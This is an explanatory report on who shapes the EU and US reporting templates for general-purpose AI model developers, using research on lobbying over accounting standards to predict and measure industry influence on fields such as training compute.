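# Who shapes the reporting templates that AI regulators impose on model developers

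## What a reporting template is and who writes it

A reporting template is a fixed list of items that a company must document or report, with rules on how much detail to give, when to give it and who receives it. Governments use templates where a company knows far more about its own affairs than outsiders do. Listed companies, for example, have long filled them in when they publish their accounts. Since August 2025 the European Union has required similar paperwork for new general-purpose AI models, which can write text or code and which other firms build products on. Some US states have passed their own reporting laws.

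Each item in a template is called a field. The developer is the company that builds the model (EU law calls it a provider), and a downstream provider is a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

The people who fill in a template usually know best what could go in it, so they often help to write it. Accounting has worked this way for decades, and the process is public and well documented, so it is the natural place to look for clues about how AI reporting templates get written.

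### One field: the computation used for training

A developer trains a model by running arithmetic steps, called floating point operations, on specialised chips. The total number of steps is the model's training compute, which gives a rough idea of what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that regulators like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it tracks the money spent, and outsiders such as the firms that rent out chips may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its developer then takes on extra duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports.

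The Act is brief about what to write down. Its list of required documentation, which a non-profit organisation reprints as the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, covers the computational resources used in training and gives the number of operations as an example. It sets no level of precision. That came later, in the *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025:

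| Recipient | Figure for training compute | When the recipient gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (the Commission unit that enforces these rules) | At least two significant figures, e.g. 2.4 × 10²⁵ | On request |
| National authorities | Order of magnitude, e.g. 10²⁴ | On request, through the AI Office |
| Downstream providers | None | Not through this field |

A national official who sees only the order of magnitude cannot tell a model trained on 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations from one trained on 2.9 × 10²⁵. The AI Office can get a more precise figure, but only by requesting it. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. A developer could therefore complete the field on release day, keep it on file for the required ten years and never send it to anyone.

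The figure also depends on which computation the developer counts. The Commission has issued guidance on this for deciding whether a model crosses the Act's thresholds. Under this guidance, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count the computation used for failed experiments or for training an older "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation.

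The Commission describes two ways to do the sum. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second and U the share of that speed actually achieved. The other works for many large language models and starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens works out to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. For threshold purposes, the Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. At that tolerance, a reported 2.4 × 10²⁵ could mean anything between about 1.7 and 3.1 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure looks more exact than it is. The form does have a separate field for describing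 the method.

Under the Code's documentation rules, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute as the *Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign the Code control the quality of their own records. The chapter does not provide for an outside audit, and for the first year the AI Office had no enforcement powers either. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

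A request gets the developer's figure to Brussels but doesn't confirm it. Erben and colleagues discuss possible ways to confirm it: comparing the results of both calculation methods, protecting whistleblowers, or monitoring large clusters of chips. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has at least opened a whistleblower tool.

Someone chose the precision, recipients, timing, counting rules and degree of checking for this single field. Changing any of them would alter what officials learn, even though the field would keep the same name.

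### How an accounting standard gets made

Accounting standards are the rules for what companies put in their financial statements, such as whether a long lease on a building counts as a debt. In the United States, a private body called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them. It has seven members, and Hart and Sledge noted in *Finalizing Standards, Fresh Direction* in late 2025 that three would finish their terms within two years. Companies in much of the rest of the world follow standards written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), based in London. The boards sometimes work together, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that they had agreed to put lease obligations on the balance sheet while they were still arguing over details.

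The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can overrule the FASB. It has legal authority over the accounts of listed companies but normally leaves the writing of standards to the board. The SEC is also involved in routine matters. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it approved the FASB's 2025 taxonomy, the set of labels that companies use in electronic filings. A company that loses its argument at the FASB can therefore take it to the SEC. No single regulator has the same power over the IASB, because each country or bloc decides for itself whether to adopt IASB standards.

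A standard starts when the board sets its agenda of problems to work on. The FASB's 2025 consultation drew more than 100 comment letters and raised over 70 issues, according to The Trusted Professional's *FASB Weighs Feedback on Future Rulemaking Priorities*. Influence at this stage is hard to see afterwards, because a topic that never gets onto the agenda has no draft to compare with anything.

Staff then research the topic, and the board debates it in open meetings. For some projects, the board first publishes a discussion document that sets out the competing views without choosing between them, according to MyEducator's textbook chapter *Development of Accounting Standards*. When the members reach a position, they vote by written ballot to issue an exposure draft, a proposed standard published for comment.

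Anyone may respond to an exposure draft with a comment letter. FASB's *Codification Improvements* (2025), a package of smaller fixes, came out on 22 January, and readers had until 22 April to reply by online form, email or post. In the next stage, redeliberation, staff summarise the letters and what they have heard from advisory groups, and the board discusses the summary in public and considers amendments, as the accounting firm PwC explains in a podcast. The meeting report in Mondaq's *On the Horizon* (2013) carried a standing warning that the board often changes an exposure draft after reading the letters and holding round tables. A second written ballot makes the standard final.

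Companies later run into cases that the drafters did not foresee, and small committees of specialists work out how the standard applies. The FASB has an Emerging Issues Task Force for this, and the IASB has an Interpretations Committee, which can explain how a standard applies to a case without changing the text.

MyEducator notes that fierce disagreements are common in this procedure and that "some people hate the FASB". The procedure is very useful to researchers because they can compare the draft, the signed letters, the record of public meetings and the final text.

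### How AI templates get made

No single board writes the templates for AI. In the EU the work happens in layers, and different people write each one.

Legislators wrote the top layer. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the central provision, sets out four duties for developers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request;
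- give downstream providers what they need to understand the model's abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the first two. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Code of Practice turns those short lists into detailed instructions. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code is voluntary, but its wording carries a good deal of practical weight. A developer that signs can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that does not sign must persuade the Commission by other adequate means and should expect more questions.

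Two of the Code's reporting documents matter most here. The Model Documentation Form applies to every signatory and mostly stays in the developer's files until an official asks for it. The Model Report is for models with systemic risk. It covers how the developer identified, tested and reduced those risks, and the developer must send it in before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

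The template for the public summary of training content has yet another author, the AI Office itself. Its *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* repeats the Act's aim of a simple document in which developers can answer in narrative form.

The Code is also temporary, because developers may rely on it only until a harmonised standard appears. Private standards organisations write these European technical standards at the Commission's request, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. So a technical committee, rather than the legislature or the group that wrote the Code, may finally decide what developers document. It is unclear when the standard will be ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites delays to the standards for high-risk AI systems, which a separate part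 of the Act covers, as one reason for its changes.

That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also affected the Code, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Previously, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The amendment removed that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

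The Commission can still fill in details by amending the annexes as technology changes and by laying down how developers must measure computation and energy use. The second power matters because whoever defines the method strongly influences the resulting figure. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation on how to measure energy use across a model's life, which took place well after the form with its energy field came out.

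In the United States, reporting requirements have so far come mainly from the states. A legislature sets out what large developers must report, and an agency works out the practical details. Under California's law on frontier models, for example, the state's Office of Emergency Services sets up the channel for incident reports.

The records showing who influenced these templates are less complete than those in accounting. Different bodies may hold the drafts, the comments and the final decisions, and may follow different rules on what they publish.

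### Capture and hollowing out

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Each part of this definition needs its own evidence, because a rule that suits companies may also suit the public, and a weak rule may result only from tired drafters working to a deadline. Complaints are weak evidence of capture. Andrews recounts that industry groups called the Code too restrictive while civil society groups called its drafters too deferential to companies, and they can't both be right about the same clause.

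Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's part in standard setting, together with the discretion the Act leaves to developers, could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Their argument is a reason to look for company influence, but taking part in standard setting shows only that a company had the opportunity. Somebody still has to find the change in the text and connect it to the company.

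A template is "hollowed out" when companies still fill it in but it no longer provides the information its makers wanted. This can happen without capture. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. If that continues, officials will learn less and less from even an accurate training compute figure, without any lobbying having taken place. Capture can also occur without hollowing out. For example, a large developer might press for an expensive extra field because smaller rivals would struggle to complete it.

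Industry influence can improve a template, because regulators often lack the facts they need to write a sensible field. Erben and colleagues admit that much of their own guidance rests on limited data and on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. An engineer at an AI company improves the template by telling a drafter that two ways of counting give different totals. The same company weakens the template if it persuades the drafter to replace a figure with a range or to drop the field, because developers then report less.

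A submission can mix technical advice with requests for different rules. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect measure for now, on the grounds that the quality of training data matters more than its volume. Outsiders can test that technical claim. The paper also calls for a capability-based alternative to compute thresholds. Depending on its wording, a capability test could bring dangerous models under the extra duties or exempt them. The way to judge such a request is to compare what a reader could learn from the completed template before and after the change.

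This report asks who changes the template and whether the resulting version serves safety, meaning that it supplies information that could change a decision about whether or how a model may be developed, released or used. The evidence for the first question is the people involved, their letters and the successive drafts. The second depends on the template's fields and what companies write in them, so a template may serve safety well even after heavy lobbying.

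## Predicting who will lobby and what they will ask for

Accounting researchers have spent decades studying who tries to influence new standards and why. Their work narrows the search for lobbying over AI templates, because anyone who knows which companies a reporting field would burden, and how, also knows which changes to look for in the drafts.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Most of this research starts from a model that the accounting scholar Sutton published in 1984. As Georgiou (2010) explains in *The IASB standard-setting process*, a party lobbies if the benefit, adjusted for the chance that lobbying will make a difference, exceeds the cost. In symbols:

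Δp × G > C

Here Δp is how much lobbying changes the probability of the outcome the party wants, G is what the party gains from that outcome, and C is the cost of lobbying.

In an invented example, a proposed field would cost one developer $2 million a year. Each of 1,000 users of the completed template, such as downstream providers, would gain $3,000 a year. A well-researched comment letter costs $50,000 and changes the probability that the field is adopted by 10 percentage points.

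| | The developer | One user | All 1,000 users together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake (G) | $2,000,000 | $3,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expected gain from a letter (Δp × G) | $200,000 | $300 | $300,000 |
| Cost of a letter (C) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Worth writing? | Yes | No | Yes, if they can organise |

The field would produce a net benefit of $1 million a year, yet the drafters hear only from the developer. A joint letter would cost the users $50 each, but users who don't pay get the same benefit as those who do, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others. Economists call this free riding. Even over five years, a single user's expected gain rises only to $1,500, far below the full price of a letter.

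Sutton expected the same imbalance in accounting between the companies that prepare accounts and the investors who use them. Investors spread their money over many companies, so any one standard matters little to them, and they struggle to put a value on better information. Companies are usually richer, and their interests are similar enough to form a temporary alliance easily.

With one more assumption, the model also predicts what a company will ask for. Suppose the developer could request a vaguer version of the field that costs $400,000 a year, which would save it $1.6 million. If drafters find this easier to accept, and the letter raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is $320,000, compared with $200,000 for a request to delete the field. The developer therefore does better by asking for the vaguer version, a change that a reader would miss by checking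 only whether the field survived.

### Do users really stay away?

The public record in accounting fits the model well. Georgiou cites a count of 13,369 comment letters on the FASB's first 100 standards, with 239 from users of accounts. The IASB received 2,245 letters between 2002 and the summer of 2005, and only 30 came from users.

But letters are only one way to lobby, so Georgiou asked users directly. In June 2006 he sent a questionnaire to 312 British investment management firms about their dealings with the IASB since 2001, and 69 replied. Of these, 14 (20%) had written a comment letter, but 31 (45%) had lobbied in some way. The most common method was to go through a trade association, which 23 firms had done.

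Firms that lobby are more likely to answer a questionnaire about lobbying, as Georgiou acknowledges. If none of the 243 firms that didn't respond had lobbied, the share that lobbied would fall from 45% to about 10%. Even then, more than twice as many firms would have lobbied as wrote letters. Counting only letters therefore underestimates how active users are, though they may still be much less active than companies.

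The firms' reasons for not lobbying support Sutton's model. Cost was important or very important to 61% of those who answered the question, compared with only 18% of companies in Georgiou's earlier survey about the British standard setter. More than half (54%) relied on others in their industry to represent them, and just 14% gave weight to the idea that the IASB would have taken their side anyway.

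The model was less accurate on timing. Sutton expected parties to lobby early, while a proposal is still easy to change. But only seven firms had lobbied while the IASB was setting its agenda, compared with 20 once an exposure draft was out. Part of the gap may be because the IASB published only four discussion papers in the period, which come earlier in the process, and 28 exposure drafts. But firms were also less active while staff were drafting than when the board formally asked for comments. If users wait to be asked, only people already in contact with the drafters will have a say in the early stages.

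### Why companies disagree with each other

A field also affects how a company looks to outsiders, so companies in the same industry can take opposite positions on it. Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, tested this on corporate submissions about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Their model combined taxes, regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs, meaning the unwelcome attention that large, profitable companies attract from government. It predicted that large companies would support the new method if it lowered their reported earnings, because lower earnings would attract less of that attention. All other companies would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to justify lobbying. The submissions were consistent with the prediction, although they concerned only one proposal.

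An AI developer could support a demanding template field for a similar reason. If its test results are strong, it gains when every company has to report theirs. Companies with weak results have reason to object.

Auditors are a useful comparison because they check accounts but do not prepare them. The companies they check also pay them, so auditors might lobby for whatever their clients want. Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014), in *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, collected 865 letters that the largest audit firms wrote on 149 FASB exposure drafts between 1973 and 2006. They looked for complaints that a draft would make accounts less reliable, meaning harder to verify. To separate justified complaints from self-interested ones, two experienced assistants who did not know the study's purpose judged whether each draft actually reduced reliability. This left 737 letters on 127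 drafts for the main comparison.

When lawsuits against auditors were more common and the SEC was bringing more enforcement cases, the firms were more likely to complain about lost reliability in drafts that did reduce it. Complaints also rose after court rulings in 1983 widened auditors' liability, fell after reforms in the 1990s narrowed it, and rose again after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The researchers found no evidence that clients' wishes for flexible rules drove the letters. That result is weaker because they inferred those wishes from facts such as the clients' size and share volatility, without reading the clients' own letters. They also caution that none of their tests can prove cause.

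However, auditors complained less than expected about drafts that extended fair-value accounting, which relies on estimates that can be very hard to check. Allen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the auditors wanted to stay on good terms with the FASB, and an auditing standard already limited their responsibility for such estimates. So people who are liable for a report may ask for facts they can verify, or accept facts they can't verify if a set procedure protects them. Outside evaluators of AI models could face the same choice if courts or regulators start to hold them responsible for dangers they missed.

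### Thin political markets

A regulator can partly remedy ordinary free riding by bringing in outside experts who have no money at stake. Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, argues that this remedy fails in accounting. He defines a thin political market as a rule-making process in which the people with the necessary expertise also have a strong commercial interest in the result, and the public gives it little attention. He estimates that between five and 50 people in the world are true experts on a typical accounting question. Much of their knowledge comes from doing the work, so a professor can't easily replace them.

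His main example is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its assets minus its debts. Under the old US rule, a company that paid $100 million for goodwill and expected it to produce revenue for ten years would record an expense of $10 million a year. On 31 May 2000, representatives of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three accounting firms attended a FASB meeting on goodwill. The banks, which earn fees from mergers, proposed that managers instead estimate the goodwill's value from time to time and record an expense only if it had fallen. In 2001 the FASB adopted rules largely along these lines.

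Goodwill stayed in the accounts, but managers now had much more control over when to admit that a purchase had gone badly. Ramanna and a co-author later found that, among companies where a loss was very likely due, only 31% had recorded it. The meeting alone does not prove that the banks caused the change.

AI shares the first feature of a thin market. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. The second feature fits less well because many people care about AI. But far fewer care whether a form requires one significant figure or two, so a template can have a thin market even when the law behind it received wide press coverage.

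Developers also have reason to expect their lobbying to work. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry self-regulation compared with earlier EU product rules. In Sutton's terms, this probably raises Δp for developers, because they take part in settling more of the detail.

### A forecast for AI templates

For each kind of field, the table below lists the companies with the most to lose and the change they would probably seek. These entries are inferences from the accounting research, not a record of what AI companies have requested.

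| Kind of field | Who bears most of the cost | Main cost | Likely request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers that used material without a licence | Liability to copyright owners; loss of secrecy | Broad categories in place of named sources |
| Computation | Developers just above a legal threshold | Extra duties and the delay they cause | Narrower counting rules; rounded figures |
| Evaluation results | Developers of the most capable models | Delayed release; liability for dangers they knew about | Summaries, a free choice of tests, later deadlines |
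| Safeguards | Developers whose safeguards are weak or untested | Liability for broken promises; help to attackers | A description of policy in place of measured performance |
| Incidents | Developers with many users, and some downstream providers | Liability and bad publicity | A narrow definition, a later deadline, confidentiality |

Training data is the field most likely to draw organised lobbying from both sides. A large publisher that might win damages or sell a licence has millions at stake, so Sutton's condition predicts that it will lobby too. Drafters may then look for a compromise over who sees the information. A developer worried only about rivals could accept giving the regulator a detailed report, but one worried about lawsuits would resist even that, because the report might later reach a court.

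The companies that care most about the rules for counting computation are those near the threshold. If a new rule excluded a tenth of a developer's operations, a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would drop to 0.99 × 10²⁵, below the EU's line for presumed systemic risk. A developer at 10²⁶ would still be above the line under the same rule. It would probably care more about how precisely it must report, since an exact figure gives rivals a clue to its spending and efficiency.

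For evaluation results, the timing could matter more to developers than the content. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $3 million a day and a proposed rule would make the developer wait two weeks after submitting its results. If those sales are lost rather than postponed, the rule would cost the developer $42 million, and a letter that cuts the chance of its adoption by 10 percentage points is worth $4.2 million. Few items on the form could cost that much. Researchers looking for lobbying should therefore read the clauses on deadlines as closely as the list of fields.

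Developers can also give a good public reason for withholding some evaluation results and details of safeguards, which is that these could help someone misuse a model. Regulators can test that reason by offering confidential reporting. If a company still objects when only a few cleared officials would see the details, keeping them from attackers can't be its only concern. Vague descriptions of safeguards also appeal to developers because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

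Incident fields have the weakest defenders because the people who would gain most from them, those a future failure would otherwise harm, don't yet know who they are. Unless charities or insurers speak for these people, drafters will hear mainly from companies that want fewer events to count as incidents. Some of the companies' requests may still be worth granting. For instance, a rule that a report is not an admission of fault lowers a company's legal risk and could lead it to report more.

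The auditor study suggests, however, that developers facing greater liability might ask for more precise rules, because a company that has followed an exact checklist can defend itself more easily. If so, requests for exact definitions should have become more common since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. A precise checklist would still be a poor result for safety if it left out the dangerous cases.

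### Early evidence from AI consultations

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After they removed very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files, 2,664 remained. Businesses submitted 709 of these, just over a quarter and more than any other group.

That is a much broader mix than in accounting, where users of accounts sent few of the letters. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because these consultations covered AI policy in general. A consultation on how to fill in a single field would probably attract fewer members of the public and a larger share of specialists.

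Tran and colleagues also counted the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The researchers suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing more informally and associations supplying the legal argument. This pattern and Georgiou's finding on trade associations are good reasons to read an association's letter alongside those of its members.

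Public comments give an incomplete picture of who is lobbying, and the gaps are systematic. Tran and colleagues note that the AI industry also has a large advantage in the media, direct lobbying and testimony to Congress. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which uses 857 submissions to the EU's AI consultations of 2020 and 2021, suggests that organisations with less direct access to officials may have stronger reasons to comment publicly. Königsgruber (2014), in *Accounting Standard Setting in Two Political Contexts*, adds that managers who want to hide bad news generally prefer not to lobby for this where investors can see. A company's absence from a consultation is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't care about the result.

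### What lobbyists know

One objection is that lobbyists know things that drafters don't, such as which ways of counting computation give different totals. Ramanna's own argument depends on this, and officials value such knowledge too. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

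The low citation rate in business comments is weak evidence against the reply, because citations are a poor measure of this kind of knowledge. An engineer who knows that a company's logs cannot separate failed training runs from successful ones has no paper to cite. The finding is better evidence against the worry that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, since businesses documented their claims less than most other organisations did, at least in these comments.

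Selective disclosure is a harder problem, because a company can tell the truth and still mention only the difficulties that support a weaker field. In the goodwill case, managers knew more than anyone else about the businesses they had bought, but they also had bonuses that depended on the valuations. Ramanna found that managers were less likely to record a loss when it would reduce the chief executive's bonus. Drafters can reduce this problem by asking the same technical question of people who would lose from the company's preferred answer, such as a rival just below the compute threshold or a publisher that wants to know what a model was trained on.

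## Measuring whether comments changed the text

A company that writes to a regulator asking for a vaguer template field may be refused, get it because of the letter, or get it for unrelated reasons. Accounting researchers try to tell these cases apart by splitting a draft standard into issues, recording what each comment letter asked for, and checking what changed in the final text. They then compare the result with what would probably have happened without the letters.

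### Splitting the draft into issues

Few commenters object to every line of a draft, so the researcher needs a list of the separate decisions in it. The FASB and the IASB make this easier by printing questions with their drafts. For *Lobbying FASB On Accounting For Investments*, Schultz and Hollister read 483 letters about a 1992 FASB draft on how companies should value the shares and bonds they own. They recorded each commenter's position on the draft as a whole and on each of the ten issues the FASB had raised in it.

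Of these letters, 400 (83%) opposed the draft, and the FASB kept the overall approach that most commenters had written to oppose. Yet on eight of the ten issues, the final standard matched what most of the commenters who addressed the issue wanted. On some of those eight, the draft already agreed with the letters, so the FASB had nothing to change. A useful list of issues therefore includes the main principle as well as the details, and marks the points where the draft and the commenters agreed from the start.

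Researchers can also work with much smaller units. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) splits the rules proposed in 29 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings into 12,243 single obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor. In an AI template, the natural unit is the field, with separate lines for its precision, recipients and deadline.

### Coding what each commenter wanted

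The next step is to record whether each commenter supported, opposed or wanted to modify each item. This is hard because experienced lobbyists seldom write "we disagree". *Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board* (Shields, Clacher and Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a Japanese analysts' association that "basically supports" a ban on moving assets between two accounting categories, but then asks for an exception when a company's business model changes. A coder who stopped at the first sentence would record support and miss the request for an exception, which the IASB later allowed.

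To deal with polite opposition on a large scale, Shields and colleagues had software score how negative each answer was. They started from a general list of negative words and removed any that made up more than 0.5% of the words in the draft, since "loss" and "risk" in a letter about financial instruments usually just name the subject. An AI study would need the same correction for words like "risk" and "harm". Each remaining word received a weight:

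w = (1 + log *tf*) / (1 + log *a*) × log (*N* / *df*)

Here *tf* is how often the word appears in the letter, *a* is the number of words in the letter, *N* is the number of letters and *df* is the number of letters that contain the word. A negative word therefore counts for more when a short letter repeats it and few other letters use it.

The score measures displeasure, but not what the writer wants instead. Letters from two groups could get the same score even if one group dislikes a field because it requires too much information and the other because it requires too little. For a reporting template, someone has to read the letters and record whether each requested change would give readers of the completed template more information or less.

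### Comparing the draft with the final text

Judging whether a provision changed also takes expertise. In the study by Shields and colleagues, four researchers, three of them senior chartered accountants, independently compared 70 proposals with the final standards. They initially disagreed on 14. After discussion, they concluded that the IASB had not adopted 28 of the 70 (40%) as proposed.

Software that measures how similar two passages look is a poor substitute for human judgment. Fan and Yao tried it, treating small differences in wording as editing and larger ones as changes of substance. They then judged 150 pairs of passages themselves, without seeing the software's results, by asking whether a company would have to do anything differently under the final text. They disagreed with each other on only six pairs, while the software caught only about half of the changes they considered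 substantive.

It would be easy to underestimate the effect of a small edit to an AI template. Replacing "before release" with "on request" changes two words in a field, but it could mean that officials never see the answer. A test of whether comments changed a template should compare what a reader could learn from the completed form under each version.

### Setting success against a baseline

A group's overall success rate can overstate its influence because it includes demands that nobody opposed. Suppose an industry group makes 60 demands about a draft template and the drafters meet 40 of them, or 67%. Nobody opposed 30 of the demands, which asked for things like a corrected cross-reference or a missing unit of measurement, and the drafters met all of those. Somebody else asked for the opposite of each of the other 30, and the drafters met 10 of them.

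| | Demands | Met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopposed | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Contested | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The group lost 20 of the 30 real disputes. If its opponents won those 20, they have the better record, even though they may have made far fewer demands.

The 30 unopposed demands are still worth examining, because excluding them could remove the most successful lobbying from the sample. Some may have gone unopposed because they were harmless, and others because nobody who would have objected was reading the draft, which is a serious possibility in a thin political market.

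Drafters also change many things that nobody has asked them to change. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Part of this 17.5-percentage-point difference arises because heavily discussed rules change more in general. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87 is also consistent with no effect.

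Their figures imply that the agency revised about 6,300 obligations, of which only 116 had drawn five or more commenters. For most of the revised obligations, the researchers found no matching comment. They did not measure how many relevant comments their matching missed, so the true share without comments is probably somewhat lower. Even so, when half of the text changes anyway, a change that follows a comment letter is weak evidence that the letter caused it.

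### What the accounting studies found

Hansen (2011) examined more than 600 letters on five IASB projects from 2002 to 2004 and found that lobbyists were more successful if they were credible and could supply useful information. According to Shields and colleagues, Hansen judged the quality of a letter by its length, the share of the board's questions it answered, and how often it referred to the IASB's own principles and to existing standards. Higher-quality letters were more successful, except those from business associations and consultants. These criteria measure effort and familiarity with the rules, both of which a large company can pay for, but not whether the information was correct.

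Shields and colleagues studied 5,078 answers in 1,695 letters about financial instruments. Open disagreement did not reliably predict whether the IASB dropped a proposal, but a negative tone did. When the tone was one standard deviation more negative than average, the predicted chance that the board would drop the proposal rose from just over 40% to just under 45%. The effect is small, and its cause is uncertain, because a bad proposal would attract negative letters and also give the board good reason to drop it. The result also depends on only 70 decisions, because all answers to the same question share one outcome.

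The financial industry had the most at stake and wrote about a third of the answers, but it was less successful than other groups. When a financial company objected to a proposal, the IASB was ten percentage points less likely to drop it. This result came from the period after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, when banks were unpopular and governments were watching the board closely. Regulators who objected did better than other groups before and after the crisis. On questions of how to classify and value assets, objectors also had more success if they helped to fund the IASB or had a compatriot on the board. Banks could also apply pressure in ways other than writing letters, including through governments.

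The number of comment letters may also matter. Procházka (2015), in *Lobbying on the IASB Standards*, counted the letters on IASB projects from 2006 to 2014. Drafts that the board later revised and reissued, or stopped work on, had received 340 letters on average, compared with 107 for drafts that became standards. He concluded that the IASB tends to give in when lobbying is massive.

The averages support a weaker conclusion. They imply that the first group has only eight drafts, and two of those, on revenue and leases, drew 986 and 760 letters. Without these two, the group's average falls to about 163, close to the median of 159 for all drafts on major projects. Large projects attract more letters and are harder to get right the first time. Procházka counted letters without coding what the writers asked for, so his figures can't show whether the board moved in the direction they wanted.

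Studies of the big accounting firms seem to contradict each other. Lysak (2020), in *The Big-4's influence on rules-based accounting standards*, scored how far 63 FASB standards shifted from general principles towards detailed rules between draft and final text. The shift was larger when the four largest firms had written long letters and used more language expressing uncertainty. Lysak attributes this to the firms wanting protection from lawsuits, which fits the earlier evidence that auditors complain more when their liability rises. But a complicated subject could also produce both long letters and detailed rules, even if the firms had no influence.

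By contrast, Bamber and McMeeking (2016), in *An examination of international accounting standard-setting due process*, found that accounting firms had significantly less influence on the IASB than other groups. Bamber and McMeeking looked at how the board treated individual suggestions on a single draft. Both results could be true, because the firms might have most of their specific requests rejected and still get a more detailed standard.

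Reviews of the wider literature are cautious. Gipper, Lombardi and Skinner (2013), in *The politics of accounting standard-setting*, concluded that politics sometimes plays a leading role in FASB standards but that researchers still need to understand it better. Kabir's *The IASB standard-setting literature* reviewed 75 studies published between 2002 and 2023. With a few exceptions, the studies did not show that any group had undue influence over the board, and no single group had systematically captured it. The board often amended its proposals after receiving comments. Kabir also notes that researchers know little about whose views count when the board sets its agenda, so the favourable findings mostly cover the later, more visible stages.

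### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree largely because they count different things as influence. Two studies of US federal rules show how much the results can differ. Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and, as Tran and colleagues report, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because a record of having considered every serious argument helps them defend their rules in court. Counting how often a regulator mentions a company would therefore exaggerate that company's influence.

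In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) describe agencies as more responsive. They used AI models to match comments from a collection of 42.3 million to the parts of the rules the comments addressed. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the matched comments when they modified a provision and from 26% when they added one.

These percentages apply only to places where the text changed. By the researchers' count, agencies modified about 8% of the provisions in their proposals and kept or dropped the rest. A commenter can't know which provisions will change, so the chance of seeing their words in the final rule is much lower than 10.8%.

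The two studies are fairly compatible, although one emphasises the comments that agencies turned down and the other those they used. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed fully or partly with 36% of the comments they answered, close to the one-third of citations that Love found alongside a change.

Commenters also choose which rules to comment on. Among the EPA obligations that drew many comments, Fan and Yao found that organisations outnumbered individuals on 13 of the 15 that the agency only edited, but on 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. Organisations may have been commenting on different rules, because the difference within the same rulemaking was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The figures therefore don't establish that the agency listened more to individuals. Fan and Yao also had to guess from titles which commenters were organisations.

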